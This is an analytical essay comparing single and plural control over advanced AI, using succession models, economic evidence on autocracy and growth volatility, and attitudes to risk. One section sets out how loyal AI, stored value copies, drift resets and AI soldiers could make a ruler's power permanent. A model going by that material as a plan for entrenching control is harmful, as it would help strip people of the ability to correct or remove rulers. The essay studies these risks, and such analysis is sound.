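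AI would make rulers better at achieving their goals, good or bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of possible rulers mean well and 30 percent mean harm. A well-meaning ruler who succeeds produces a future worth +1, a harmful ruler who succeeds produces −1, and any ruler who fails produces −0.5. The table compares rulers who succeed 60 percent of the time with rulers whose AI makes them succeed every time.

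| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best result | 42% | 70% |
| Chance of the worst result | 18% | 30% |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.84 | 0.92 |

In this example, AI makes single control much better on average, and it would improve the average as long as more than a quarter of possible rulers meant well. It also makes the worst result more likely, because cruel rulers stop making mistakes. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about what the ruler wants, which outsiders find hardest to observe and an obedient AI won't correct.

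Some errors fall between the two categories. A ruler who believes that digital minds can't suffer might order billions of them to do unpleasant work forever. An AI adviser might be able to correct this belief, but a ruler who sees no problem may have no reason to ask.

### Successors

The usual remedy for a bad ruler is to wait for the next one. Suppose that twenty rulers follow one another, that their draws are independent, and that the value of the future is the average over their equally long reigns. In the 10 percent example, the standard deviation of that average is 0.30/√20, or about 0.067, compared with 0.30 if the first ruler stays forever. The mean is 0.1 in both cases. Because rulers die, even absolute monarchies have had some diversification across successive rulers, although only one person ruled at a time.

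But successors aren't independent if rulers choose their own. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, modelled organizations in which good managers are better than bad ones at picking good managers. Let a good manager pick a good successor with probability q₁ and a bad manager with a smaller probability q₂. After many successions, the chance that any given manager is good settles at

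z = q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂)

If q₁ is 0.55 and q₂ is 0.05, then z is 0.10, as in the running example. The correlation between successive rulers is q₁ − q₂, or 0.5. Twenty reigns then count as only about seven independent ones, and the standard deviation of their average is 0.11 instead of 0.067. Dynasties in which sons closely resemble their fathers benefit even less from succession.

Sah and Stiglitz were mainly interested in a boss who appoints everyone else. They compared organizations in which each manager picks one successor with organizations in which the boss picks all of them. The expected number of good managers is the same, but it varies more when one person makes all the appointments, because a good boss tends to fill many posts well and a bad boss tends to fill many posts badly. If one boss fills M posts, their result gives

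variance of the share of good managers = z(1 − z) × [Q² + (1 − Q²)/M], where Q = q₁ − q₂

This is the earlier formula for correlated draws, with Q² as the correlation between any two appointees. With the same numbers, if ten managers each inherited their post from a different predecessor, the share who are good has a standard deviation of 0.095, and there is a 35 percent chance that none is good. If one boss appointed all ten, the standard deviation rises to 0.17 and the chance that none is good to 54 percent. Even a thousand appointees of one boss count as no more than four independent draws.

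A government with hundreds of ministers, generals and AI supervisors may still be close to single control if one person appointed them all. Cotton-Barratt similarly thinks that when designing a very powerful AI project, it may be especially important that nobody has too much control over who else has power, because anyone who did could end up controlling the whole organization.

Sah and Stiglitz show that, for a pair of managers, central appointment can raise or lower expected output, depending on how much a second good manager adds. If the second adds less than the first, as in a crisis team where one sensible person can stop a disaster, central appointment lowers expected output, because having two good managers some of the time doesn't make up for having none at other times. It raises expected output when the second adds more than the first, as in a space mission that fails unless every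 department does its job.

### Damage that outlasts the ruler

The results of twenty reigns average out only if each new ruler can repair the damage done by the last. Sah considers a society whose performance falls sharply once its capital drops below some threshold. He compares it to a country that loses its credit rating, after which loans become ruinously expensive, projects stop and industries decay for years. One bad dictator can push a society below the threshold in a few periods, leaving better successors to govern a society that still performs badly. Centralized societies fall below the threshold more often because their results vary more, so they fall further behind over time, even if central planning has large advantages.

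Suppose that 10 percent of possible rulers are ruinous, that a society collapses permanently if ruinous people hold most of the power during any term, and that there are twenty terms.

| Who rules | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| One ruler at a time, with a new one each term | 88% |
| Ten equal rulers at a time, with ten new ones each term | 0.3% |
| One permanent ruler | 10% |

Ten rulers are much safer than one, as Sah's argument predicts. But when damage is permanent, replacing a sole ruler every term is far more dangerous than keeping the same one, because each replacement is another chance of getting a ruinous ruler.

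This is a serious argument for permanent rule over a chain of short-lived autocrats, but it assumes that a ruler who starts out decent stays that way. If the permanent ruler's character changes as much between terms as it would if a new ruler took over, the chance of collapse is again 88 percent. The optimists expect secure rulers to change a great deal, so their case depends on nearly all of that change being for the better. The table also assumes that no member of the group of ten can cause a collapse alone, but a member with powerful weapons might be able to.

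### How AI could make rule permanent

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that roughly human-level AI would make it possible to keep an institution and its values stable for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The essay focuses on whether this is feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It divides the problem into preserving the values, acting on them faithfully and stopping anyone from interfering.

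A written constitution preserves values badly, because later readers have to guess how its writers would have judged things they never imagined. A stored AI mind that had discussed thousands of cases with a ruler could answer such questions. So could a whole-brain emulation, a digital copy of the ruler's brain, if anyone learns to make one. Digital copies also needn't decay, because an institution could compare several and keep the version that most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error in some piece of data, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. With eleven copies, the chance is below one in a billion. If the institution kept copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

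AI systems could still drift away from the original values as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could reset its AI systems often, test them in simulations, or start up an unaltered copy of the original for important decisions. It could also ask many slightly different systems and follow the majority, which would remove random drift and help preserve the ruler's values. An extremely cautious institution could ban any philosophy that might change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues consider preventing drift less certain than storing the values, since nobody can list every possible source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within.

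Past regimes have fallen for reasons that might no longer apply. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers have lost power when soldiers refused to fight for them, and loyal AI soldiers wouldn't refuse. Rulers have also died, which medicine might prevent, but this may matter less than it seems. In an analysis cited by Forethought, Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age can remove them, so loyal AI could extend their rule much more than longer life would.

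A ruler could end up with a permanent regime without planning one from the start. AI could change technology and politics so fast that a ruler would need an unusually stable regime just to stay in power for a normal lifetime. Once the surveillance and loyal AI were in place, staying in power for a few more centuries might take little extra effort. But Finnveden and colleagues accept that hardly anybody might choose to build an institution they couldn't later change. In that case, a ruler might hold power permanently but still be able to change their plans.

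### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterward. They showed that if people will learn more about the costs and benefits later, they should count losing the chance to use that knowledge as an extra cost of developing now. *Option value* is the value of keeping such a choice open. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, because waiting can raise the average outcome.

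The ruler from the first section has a 70 percent chance of producing a future worth 80 and a 30 percent chance of producing one worth 10, for an average of 59. Suppose plural control is certain to produce a future worth 55. Anyone who has to make a permanent choice today, and cares only about the average, should choose the ruler. But if people can keep plural control for now, find out what the candidate is like, and hand over power only if the candidate is good, the average rises to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 55, or 72.5. Waiting is worth it unless the delay lowers that average by more than 13.5 points. If people judge the candidate correctly only 80 percent of the time, waiting still gives an average of 66.3.

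The option to wait is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. They may learn very little, because they can't observe how someone uses absolute power without handing it over. A trial period would help only if the candidate couldn't cancel it, and even then a clever candidate would behave well until it ended.

A single ruler can keep options open too. People with secure power have a selfish reason to avoid fixed plans, which would limit their own freedom. A ruler could postpone every major decision about space for a thousand years, let people debate what to do with it, and then share out control. On this view, single control is more flexible because one person can always divide power later, whereas moving from plural to single control without a war may be much harder.

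However, only the ruler can use that flexibility. In the example, a well-meaning ruler who learns that plural control would be better can step down, but a ruler who means harm won't, so the 30 percent chance of a future worth 10 remains. Cotton-Barratt also notes that someone who values keeping options open has a reason to keep all the power, even if sharing it would be better, because giving it away closes off choices. A careful ruler could therefore delay the handover forever.

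Plural control can also become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues describe how rival powers could design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them and give those systems enough weapons to defend it. Groups of settlers who leave for distant stars in different directions might never be able to coordinate again, whatever they later learn. A permanent settlement among a hundred random people from the 10 percent pool would reliably fix the share of control in good hands at around a tenth. That avoids the worst result but gives up the chance that people would later agree on something better.

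Some permanence may be desirable whether one person or many hold power. Finnveden and colleagues give basic rights and bans on weapons that could destroy civilization as examples. They also suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Its founders would then determine how later generations can change their minds, but not what they conclude. A sole ruler could set up such an institution just as a hundred power-holders could, but only by giving up the power to overrule it.

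## What the records of governments and firms show

Sah thought his argument helped explain economic history after the Second World War. He points out that the great majority of developing countries had highly centralized governments in the decades after the war, mostly dictatorships, and that all but a handful did badly. South Korea, Singapore and later Indonesia were among the exceptions, and their fast growth led many people to conclude that poor countries need a strong central authority to get started.

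He interprets Soviet history similarly. Outside observers thought the Soviet economy did remarkably well in some periods, but its performance over the whole seventy years was disappointing. One would expect both good and bad stretches if a few fallible people make all the important decisions.

This doesn't show that concentrated power widens the spread of outcomes. Sah didn't compare these countries with a group of decentralized ones, and a few successes among many failures could also mean only that dictatorship is worse on average. Later researchers have made the comparison using data on economic growth.

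### Growth under democracies and dictatorships

Suppose three dictatorships grow at a steady 0, 3 and 6 percent a year, while a fourth alternates between growing 9 percent and shrinking 3 percent. The first three end up far apart, though none has an unusual year. The fourth averages about 3 percent, the same as the second, but its growth swings widely from year to year. The spread between countries, the swings within a country and the average growth rate are therefore separate things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. The spread between countries is most relevant to the question about a permanent ruler, because it indicates how far apart lasting results can be.

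Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested Sah's conjecture. They found that growth varies more under autocracy, both between countries and within them, and that the best and the worst performers are both more likely to be autocracies. Some measures of government policy also vary more under autocracy. The blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, citing their work, puts the variance of growth at 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large. If all of this variance came from rulers, and a dictatorship counted as one draw, a democracy would count as 4.5 independent draws. But harvests, wars and export prices also affect growth, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the difference.

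Estimates of income per person that go back to 1800 allow a longer comparison. The table covers the two decades from 1990 to 2009. A country counts as a democracy if it had competitive multiparty elections and at least half of adults could vote. Each result is one country's average growth over one decade.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 154 | 145 |
| Variance of growth | 5.5 | 23.1 |
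| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Share with negative growth | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Share with growth above 10 percent a year | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Both extremes were more common under autocracy, but the bad one was much more common than the good one. The difference isn't always this large. From 1800 to 2009, the variance was 9.4 for autocracies and 6.0 for democracies. Between 1900 and 1939, it was higher for democracies, several of which were hit hard by the First World War and the Great Depression.

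Autocracies also tend to be poorer, and growth varies more in poor countries whoever governs them. Poverty explains only part of the difference, since even among countries that aren't rich, long-term growth varies more across autocracies than across democracies.

It is harder to tell whether democracy causes steadier growth, because stable countries may be more likely to become democracies. Mobarak (2005), in *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development*, tried to solve this problem with an instrument, a characteristic that affects how democratic a country is but shouldn't affect its growth swings in any other way. He used whether a country is Muslim, and found that democracy does reduce volatility. But several Muslim countries depend on oil, and changes in the oil price affect growth under any form of government, so the instrument may not meet this condition. Mobarak also found that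 countries with more diversified economies have steadier growth.

In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple compared the volatility of economic growth across 98 to 151 countries in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of a country's annual growth within the decade. After they adjusted for characteristics such as geography, religion and legal history, democracy lowered volatility by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the decade.

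They also used an instrument for democracy based on how long the ancestors of a country's people lived under the medieval Western and Eastern Churches. The idea is that the Catholic Church's marriage rules broke up clans, which helped more participatory institutions develop. The instrument gave larger estimates, of 2.0 to 9.4 percentage points, but it predicted democracy only weakly in some decades, which makes the estimates less trustworthy. When they left out rich countries, the results were clear only for the 1980s and 1990s.

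The study's definition of democracy may also exaggerate the effect. A country counts as democratic only if it was a democracy for the entire decade, so a country that had a coup or a revolution halfway through goes into the other group. Some of that group's volatility may therefore come from changing the system of government rather than from dictatorship.

Comparing a country with itself at different times removes the influence of its fixed traits, such as climate. In data covering 163 countries and more than two centuries, growth becomes steadier as a country becomes more democratic. However, the estimated effect is about a third as large as in comparisons between countries, which suggests that lasting differences between countries explain much of the gap found in those comparisons.

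The same data don't fit the averaging formula very well. With independent draws, the spread should narrow most when going from one power-holder to a few. But volatility is about the same throughout the lower half of a scale from least to most democratic, and drops sharply only in the upper half. One explanation is that a mildly autocratic country may have a parliament and several parties on paper while the president can still overrule them all, so there is still only one real power-holder. Another is that half-democratic countries are politically unstable, which could cancel out the benefit of sharing power.

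### Do the rulers themselves make the difference?

The wider spread of growth rates under autocracy may not come from differences between individual autocrats. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) lists three explanations that researchers have offered. The first is that good autocrats cause high growth and bad ones cause low growth, while leaders of democracies make little difference. The second is that some autocratic systems are better than others, regardless of who rules. The third is that democracies cope better with outside shocks, such as a collapse in export prices. Only the first is directly about the gamble on one ruler's values and competence.

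Comparing growth under different leaders doesn't settle whether leaders affect growth, because growth also affects who is in power. A recession can make a president lose an election, and a boom can prevent a coup. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 of these deaths between 1945 and 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it.

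Growth would differ somewhat between the two periods even if leaders had no influence. Let σ be the standard deviation of a country's annual growth from causes other than its leader. If years are independent, a five-year average has variance σ²/5, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken divided the square of each actual change in average growth by this expected variance (with some corrections for years that aren't independent) and averaged the results. This average, J, should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. Across all 57 deaths, J was 1.31.

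They then estimated how much growth depends on the leader. Let θ be the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, T the number of years in each period, and ρ the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's. Then

θ² = σ²(J − 1) / [T(1 − ρ)]

If σ is 6 percentage points, T is 5 and ρ is 0, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

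For autocrats, J was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 50 percent richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth. If successive autocrats resemble each other, comparing growth before and after a death understates the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, as in the earlier example of managers who choose their own successors, the true effect would be about 3 percentage points a year.

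In some countries, growth changed sharply after the leader died. China grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. In Mozambique, Samora Machel nationalized all private land, and income per person shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year for eleven years. After he died in 1986, his successor moved toward free markets and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4 percent a year. But many other deaths made no visible difference, and a change in growth after a death can be a coincidence, so the test uses all the cases together.

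The shock of losing a leader probably doesn't explain Jones and Olken's results, because the effect remained when they left out the first year or two after each death. They also found no unusual change in growth five or six years before the deaths, when no change was expected.

Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in countries without political parties and absent in countries with them. It was also much stronger in countries without a legislature. This fits the idea that a ruler's personality matters most when nobody can block the ruler's decisions. However, in the data that go back two centuries, autocracies with capable legislatures or impartial civil services don't have noticeably steadier growth than other autocracies. Well-organized parties may help, but the evidence for this disappears in comparisons between different periods in the same country. So it isn't clear which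 restraints on an autocrat work.

On average, growth hardly changed after a leader's death, so the leaders who died were about as good for growth as their successors. How long a leader had been in office also didn't predict whether growth would rise or fall afterwards. If power makes rulers worse, the effect doesn't seem to show up consistently in growth rates, though a ruler can become much crueller without slowing the economy.

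The study's main weakness is its small sample. Splitting 57 deaths into those of autocrats and democrats, and then splitting the autocrats again, leaves few deaths in each group. The poorest countries showed no effect, perhaps because their governments were too weak to carry out anyone's plans. The leaders who died were also about eight years older than the typical leader, though similar in other respects.

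### Telling good rulers from lucky ones

We can know that rulers matter without knowing which ones are good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) explains that Jones and Olken estimated how much leaders differ as a group, which is little help in judging a particular leader. The paper estimated the contribution to growth of every national leader since 1950 and found that few had a statistically significant effect, positive or negative.

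A rough calculation from Jones and Olken's figures shows why it is so hard to separate a leader's effect on growth from luck. It assumes that leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that everything else has a standard deviation of 6 points a year and is independent from year to year. Over five years, luck alone gives average growth a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so differences between leaders account for only about a quarter of the variance in average growth. Over twenty years, they account for little more than half.

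Easterly and Pennings's result is consistent with the diversification argument and in one way supports it. If economists with decades of data can't reliably identify the good rulers afterwards, people choosing a controller for advanced AI shouldn't be confident that a track record is enough to judge by. But the result is also a reason to doubt stories that credit an economic miracle to one wise dictator.

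Blaming a dictator for a disaster may be safer than crediting one for success. Growth has been significantly lower after autocrats with poor economic records took power than before, so they didn't simply inherit a slump.

### Why so many of the fastest growers are autocracies

Autocracies have been among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries. They made up six of the ten fastest growers in the 1990s, nine in the 2000s and five between 2010 and 2016. Supporters of strong leadership could reasonably cite these countries, especially as several of the successes, such as Singapore and Vietnam, were long-lasting. But autocracies also made up all ten of the slowest growers in the 1990s, five in the 2000s and seven between 2010 and 2016.

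Some of the fast growth had little to do with anyone's leadership. Equatorial Guinea was among the fastest growers of the 1990s because of oil, and among the slowest after 2010, when oil prices fell. Angola and Iraq grew quickly in the 2000s because they were recovering from wars. A collapse and recovery can put the same country among the slowest growers in one decade and the fastest in the next. If income per person halves over ten years and then doubles over the next ten, growth averages about −6.7 percent a year and then 7.2 percent, although income ends up where it started.

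Authoritarian governments also exaggerate their economic growth. Satellite images of a country's lights at night give a rough measure of its economic activity that its government can't easily fake. Comparing these images with official statistics suggests that the most authoritarian governments report annual growth averaging 1.15 to 1.3 times the true rate. Researchers estimate that China's true growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year below the official figure.

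This alone could create some of the extra spread. If every autocracy reported 1.3 times its true growth rate, the standard deviation would rise by 30 percent and the variance by 69 percent, which couldn't explain a variance four times as large as in democracies. If governments instead added the same amount to every figure, they would raise the average without changing the spread. Missing data makes the spread look smaller, because some of the worst performers, such as North Korea under Kim Jong Il and Afghanistan under the Taliban, published little or no data and so drop out of many comparisons.

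Democracy's effect on average growth is more disputed than its effect on how much growth varies. Early studies mostly found that democracy had no effect on average growth or reduced it, while later ones have tended to find a benefit or no clear effect. An influential estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues is that becoming a democracy makes a country 20 percent richer in the long run. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, Eberhardt (2019) found a benefit about half as large after allowing the effect to differ between countries and accounting for events that affect many countries at once. If either estimate is right, countries don't have to sacrifice average growth to get steadier growth.

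*The Political U* (2026) reports that countries with intermediate levels of democracy have lower predicted incomes than both full democracies and full autocracies. These are simple correlations, so they don't prove that partial democracy causes lower incomes. But they are a reason not to assume that a compromise between single and plural control would have some of the advantages of each.

### Powerful chief executives

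Companies offer another test of the prediction. Jones and Olken note that economists have taken the influence of individual personalities seriously mainly in studies of chief executives.

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, reasoned that chief executives can affect a company's results only if they control its important decisions, so companies with more powerful chief executives should have more variable results. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, also held the other top titles, or were the only insider on the board. As they predicted, share returns were more variable at companies run by powerful chief executives.

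Such comparisons are difficult partly because founders often run young companies in new industries, where share prices would be volatile under any boss. A risky business may also need somebody who can decide quickly, in which case the risk leads to the concentrated power and not the other way round.

Even the most powerful chief executive works under limits that a sole controller of advanced AI wouldn't face. Customers can leave, courts can intervene and a company that loses enough money goes bankrupt. Investors can also spread their money over many companies, so any single one can be a gamble without much harm.

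### From economic growth to AI-backed rule

Growth rates are a poor measure of how good a future is. A dictator can build ports and railways while filling prisons with critics, and a country can grow slowly because its people prefer long holidays. Measuring how much rulers' values vary therefore takes more than data on national income.

Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, used data from more than 100 countries to test whether growth varies so much under dictators because some care about their people and others don't. If so, the caring ones should also do unusually well at things like health and education. They combined several indicators of this kind with signs of careful decision-making into a single score for what they call long-term benevolence.

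They found that, whatever level of this score one picks, a democracy was at least as likely as an autocracy to score above it. In every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, democracy was associated with a score at least 0.85 standard deviations higher. Someone hoping for an exceptionally benevolent government would therefore have had better odds under democracy, even if they didn't mind risk. Some autocracies did score high, such as Singapore in the 2010s. The score measures benevolence only indirectly, so a ruler who cares deeply but governs badly will look indifferent.

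Millemaci and colleagues conclude that the rapid growth of some autocracies probably came from self-interest. A dictator who expects to tax an economy for decades wants it to grow, and prosperity makes a rebellion less likely. This is a reason to doubt that a sole ruler with AI would repeat the best autocratic successes. As the previous section explained, such a ruler wouldn't need people's labour or taxes, so a selfish one would have much less reason to make them prosperous.

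Self-interest may also have made past rulers look more alike than they were. A kind king and a greedy one both wanted good harvests. If AI removes the greedy king's reason to care about farmers, the two might govern very differently, and outcomes would vary more than growth data suggest. Better advice could reduce that variation by preventing honest mistakes like the campaign against sparrows. The historical data don't separate rulers' aims from their mistakes well enough to show which effect would be larger.

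Another problem with using democracies as evidence for plural control is that a democracy usually has one government at a time, which makes one set of decisions for everybody. Its growth may be steady because voters can remove a leader who ruins the economy, and because leaders know this and avoid the worst policies. This differs from averaging the decisions of many people who each control their own share. If a hundred people owned all the powerful AI and nobody could remove any of them, their decisions would still be averaged, but they would not face elections. The evidence therefore supports accountable government more directly than it supports dividing control among a fixed group of owners.

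All of these rulers also governed one country among many. Idi Amin lost power in 1979 after Tanzania's army invaded Uganda. People fled bad governments for better ones, and after Mao's death China's leaders could see how much richer their neighbours had become. Even an economic collapse did limited damage to the rest of the world. If a country with 1 percent of the world's economy shrinks by 8 percent in a year, as Mozambique did on average under Machel, the world economy loses less than a tenth of a percent. A ruler of the whole world could cause the same percentage loss everywhere at once, and there would be no other country to remove the ruler, take in refugees or try a different policy.

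## Whether the spread of outcomes matters: attitudes to risk

Even if single control widens the spread of outcomes, it isn't obvious that this should count against it. In the first section's example, dividing the future between two rulers made the worst result less likely but left the average at 59 points. A *risk-neutral* chooser considers only the average, so they would have no preference between the two arrangements. They would choose single control if it raised the average even slightly, to 59.1.

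The narrower spread could be better because each extra point adds less real value than the last. It could also be better because the chooser objects to risk itself, even when every point is worth the same. These reasons have different implications, though people often confuse them.

### The shape of value

A *value function* gives a number for how good the future is when actors with good values hold a share s of control, scaled so that the value is 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 1. The function is *linear* if every extra percent of control adds the same amount of value, *concave* if each extra percent adds less than the one before, and *convex* if each adds more. Lifeguards on a small beach have concave value, because the first one prevents most of the drownings. Telephones in a village have convex value, because each new one can be connected to all the earlier ones.

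In the pool where 10 percent of actors have good values, s under single control is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With a very large number of independent actors, s is almost exactly 0.1.

| Value function | Average value under single control | Value of a certain 10 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Concave: √s | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Convex: s² | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Threshold: 1 if s is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
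| Threshold: 1 if s is at least 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Single control scores 0.1 on every function because a sole ruler produces only the two extremes, which are always worth 0 and 1. So the comparison depends entirely on how good a future would be if good actors held a tenth of control. That future would be worthless if good actors need a majority to achieve anything, and nearly ideal if a small protected minority can preserve most of what matters.

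Under the square root, a single ruler would need a 32 percent chance of having good values to match plural control. The screening test in the section on selection raised the chance from 10 to 31 percent, just short of that. But people could also use the test to screen the members of a large group. That would put about 31 percent of control in good hands, which is worth 0.55.

A real group doesn't deliver exactly its average share. For a smooth value function and a fairly narrow spread, the average value is roughly

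average value ≈ v(μ) + ½ × v″(μ) × σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the share, and v″ measures how the function curves. It is negative for a concave function, zero for a linear one and positive for a convex one. With a hundred actors and the square root, the correction is only about −0.004, and the average value is 0.31. With ten actors, the exact average is 0.25, so one ruler who has passed the screening test would be a better bet than ten people who haven't taken it.

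### Where the curve might come from

MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in their essay on moral convergence that a small group of power-holders is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. They summarized the essay in a forum post, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), where a commenter called OscarD objected on 11 August 2025 that this was possibly the wrong reason to worry. A small random group is more likely to contain nobody with the correct view, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people, so shrinking the group only raises the variance. OscarD thought this was still bad on average if value is concave, so that having 10 percent of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1 percent. MacAskill replied the next day that this was the argument he and Moorhouse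 had meant.

In this exchange the concavity comes from trade, which lets a minority get much of what it wants without controlling much. Concavity could also come from an upper limit on how good a future can be. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or nearby, with hardly any suffering. Many people feel that such a future would be most of the way to the best possible one, and that a future spread over billions of galaxies couldn't be worth a large risk of losing it.

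Forethought doubts that this intuition matters much in practice. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over a small enough range, any smooth curve is almost a straight line. Suppose that value is the square root of the total good, and that the best human future would add 1 unit to 1,000 units elsewhere. A guaranteed tenth of that future is then worth only about 0.02 percent more than a one-in-ten chance of all of it. Without the aliens, the guaranteed tenth would be worth more than three times as much as the gamble. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that it seems absurd for the best choice today to depend on how well ancient or alien societies fared.

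The concavity from trade survives this objection because it concerns how much good a given share of control can achieve, which aliens beyond our reach don't affect. So the case for spreading power is more secure if it rests on trade than on the idea that a decent future is nearly as good as an ideal one.

Value can also be convex, depending on how people divide control. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. One very low factor makes the product low even if the others are high, much as severe depression can spoil an otherwise good life. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03.

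Suppose a ruler's quality is a number between 0 and 1 that determines every factor the ruler controls. One ruler who controls all five factors produces an average value of 1/6 (about 0.17), because the factors rise and fall together. Five rulers who control one factor each produce an average of 0.03. If the five instead divide the territory, and each controls all five factors in one fifth of it, the average is again 0.17, and the spread is narrower than under one ruler. In this model, giving different people different regions is much safer than giving one person the economy, another the law and a third the treatment of digital minds.

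### When harm grows with the number of actors

Moorhouse also answered the commenter on 12 August. He agreed that concavity gives a reason to want at least some good actors, but noted that reasonable views of this kind are more sensitive to bad things than to good ones. There may also be particular ways for one actor to cause great harm, in which case expected harm could grow with the number of actors much as expected good does.

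To see how much this could matter, suppose that each actor has a 10 percent chance of being good and a separate 5 percent chance of being actively harmful, while the rest make no difference. Let g be the share of control held by good actors and h the share held by harmful ones, and let

value = √g − 5√h

Under single control, the average value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.05 × 5, or −0.15. With very many actors, g is 0.1 and h is 0.05, so the value is 0.32 − 1.12, or −0.80. Dividing control now makes the average much worse, because harmful actors are certain to have some power and the first few percent they hold does much of the damage. With these shares, plural control has the higher average value only if harm has less than about 1.25 times the weight of good.

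The result changes if harm is proportional to the harmful share, so that 5h replaces 5√h. Single control still gives −0.15, but plural control gives +0.07, because dividing control then leaves the expected harm unchanged and keeps the benefit from the concave part.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to think that harm is closer to proportional. It imagines a solar system full of people in agony, and a technology that would either end their civilization painlessly or make it ten times as large. If the larger civilization would be ten times as bad, someone should use the technology only when the chance of enlarging it is below 10 percent. Forethought finds this fairly plausible, even though a utopia ten times as large seems far less than ten times as good.

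Some views on which value has both an upper and a lower limit support Moorhouse's concern. Suppose the two limits are equally far from zero, and one star system of flourishing or misery is enough to get more than halfway to the corresponding limit. If goods and bads count separately, a single miserable star system then cancels out more than half of the value of a universe in which every other star system flourishes. A hundred actors, each with a 5 percent chance of being harmful, would include at least one harmful actor more than 99 percent of the time. But Forethought thinks a real lower limit is implausible. Someone who believed in one, and lived in a world already close to it, could justify adding any amount of misery to gain a little happiness.

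Moorhouse's reply is therefore strongest if harmful actors have a special way to multiply the damage they do, such as threats or weapons. If they can only misuse their own share, dividing control doesn't give them more influence on average.

### Disliking risk itself

So far, a narrow spread of outcomes has been better only because each additional good adds less value than the last. A person can also dislike risk when every additional good adds the same value. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets as much pleasure from her two hundredth new species as from her first. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational, and diminishing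 pleasure can't explain the choice.

Diminishing value also doesn't easily explain ordinary caution about money. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, and only because extra money mattered less to them, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 billion. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes this theorem as strong evidence that diminishing value can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

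The best-known theory that separates the two attitudes is *risk-weighted expected utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) summarizes in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, P₃ the probability of doing at least as well as u₃, and so on. Then

risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

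The chooser is sure of at least the worst outcome and counts it in full. Each improvement on it is multiplied by a weight, r(P), where P is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(P) is simply P, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(P) is P², an improvement with a 50 percent chance counts for a quarter of its size, so the chooser is averse to risk. If r(P) is √P, the chooser likes risk.

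The single ruler in the 59-point example has a 70 percent chance of producing 80 points and otherwise produces 10. With r(P) = P², this gamble is worth 10 + 0.7² × 70, or 44.3. If two rulers each control half the future, there is a 91 percent chance of at least 45 points and a 49 percent chance of 80. That gamble is worth 10 + 0.91² × 35 + 0.49² × 35, or 47.4. Both gambles average 59 points, but the risk-averse chooser prefers two rulers. The preference isn't strong, since raising the single ruler's chance of producing 80 points from 70 to about 73 percent would cancel it.

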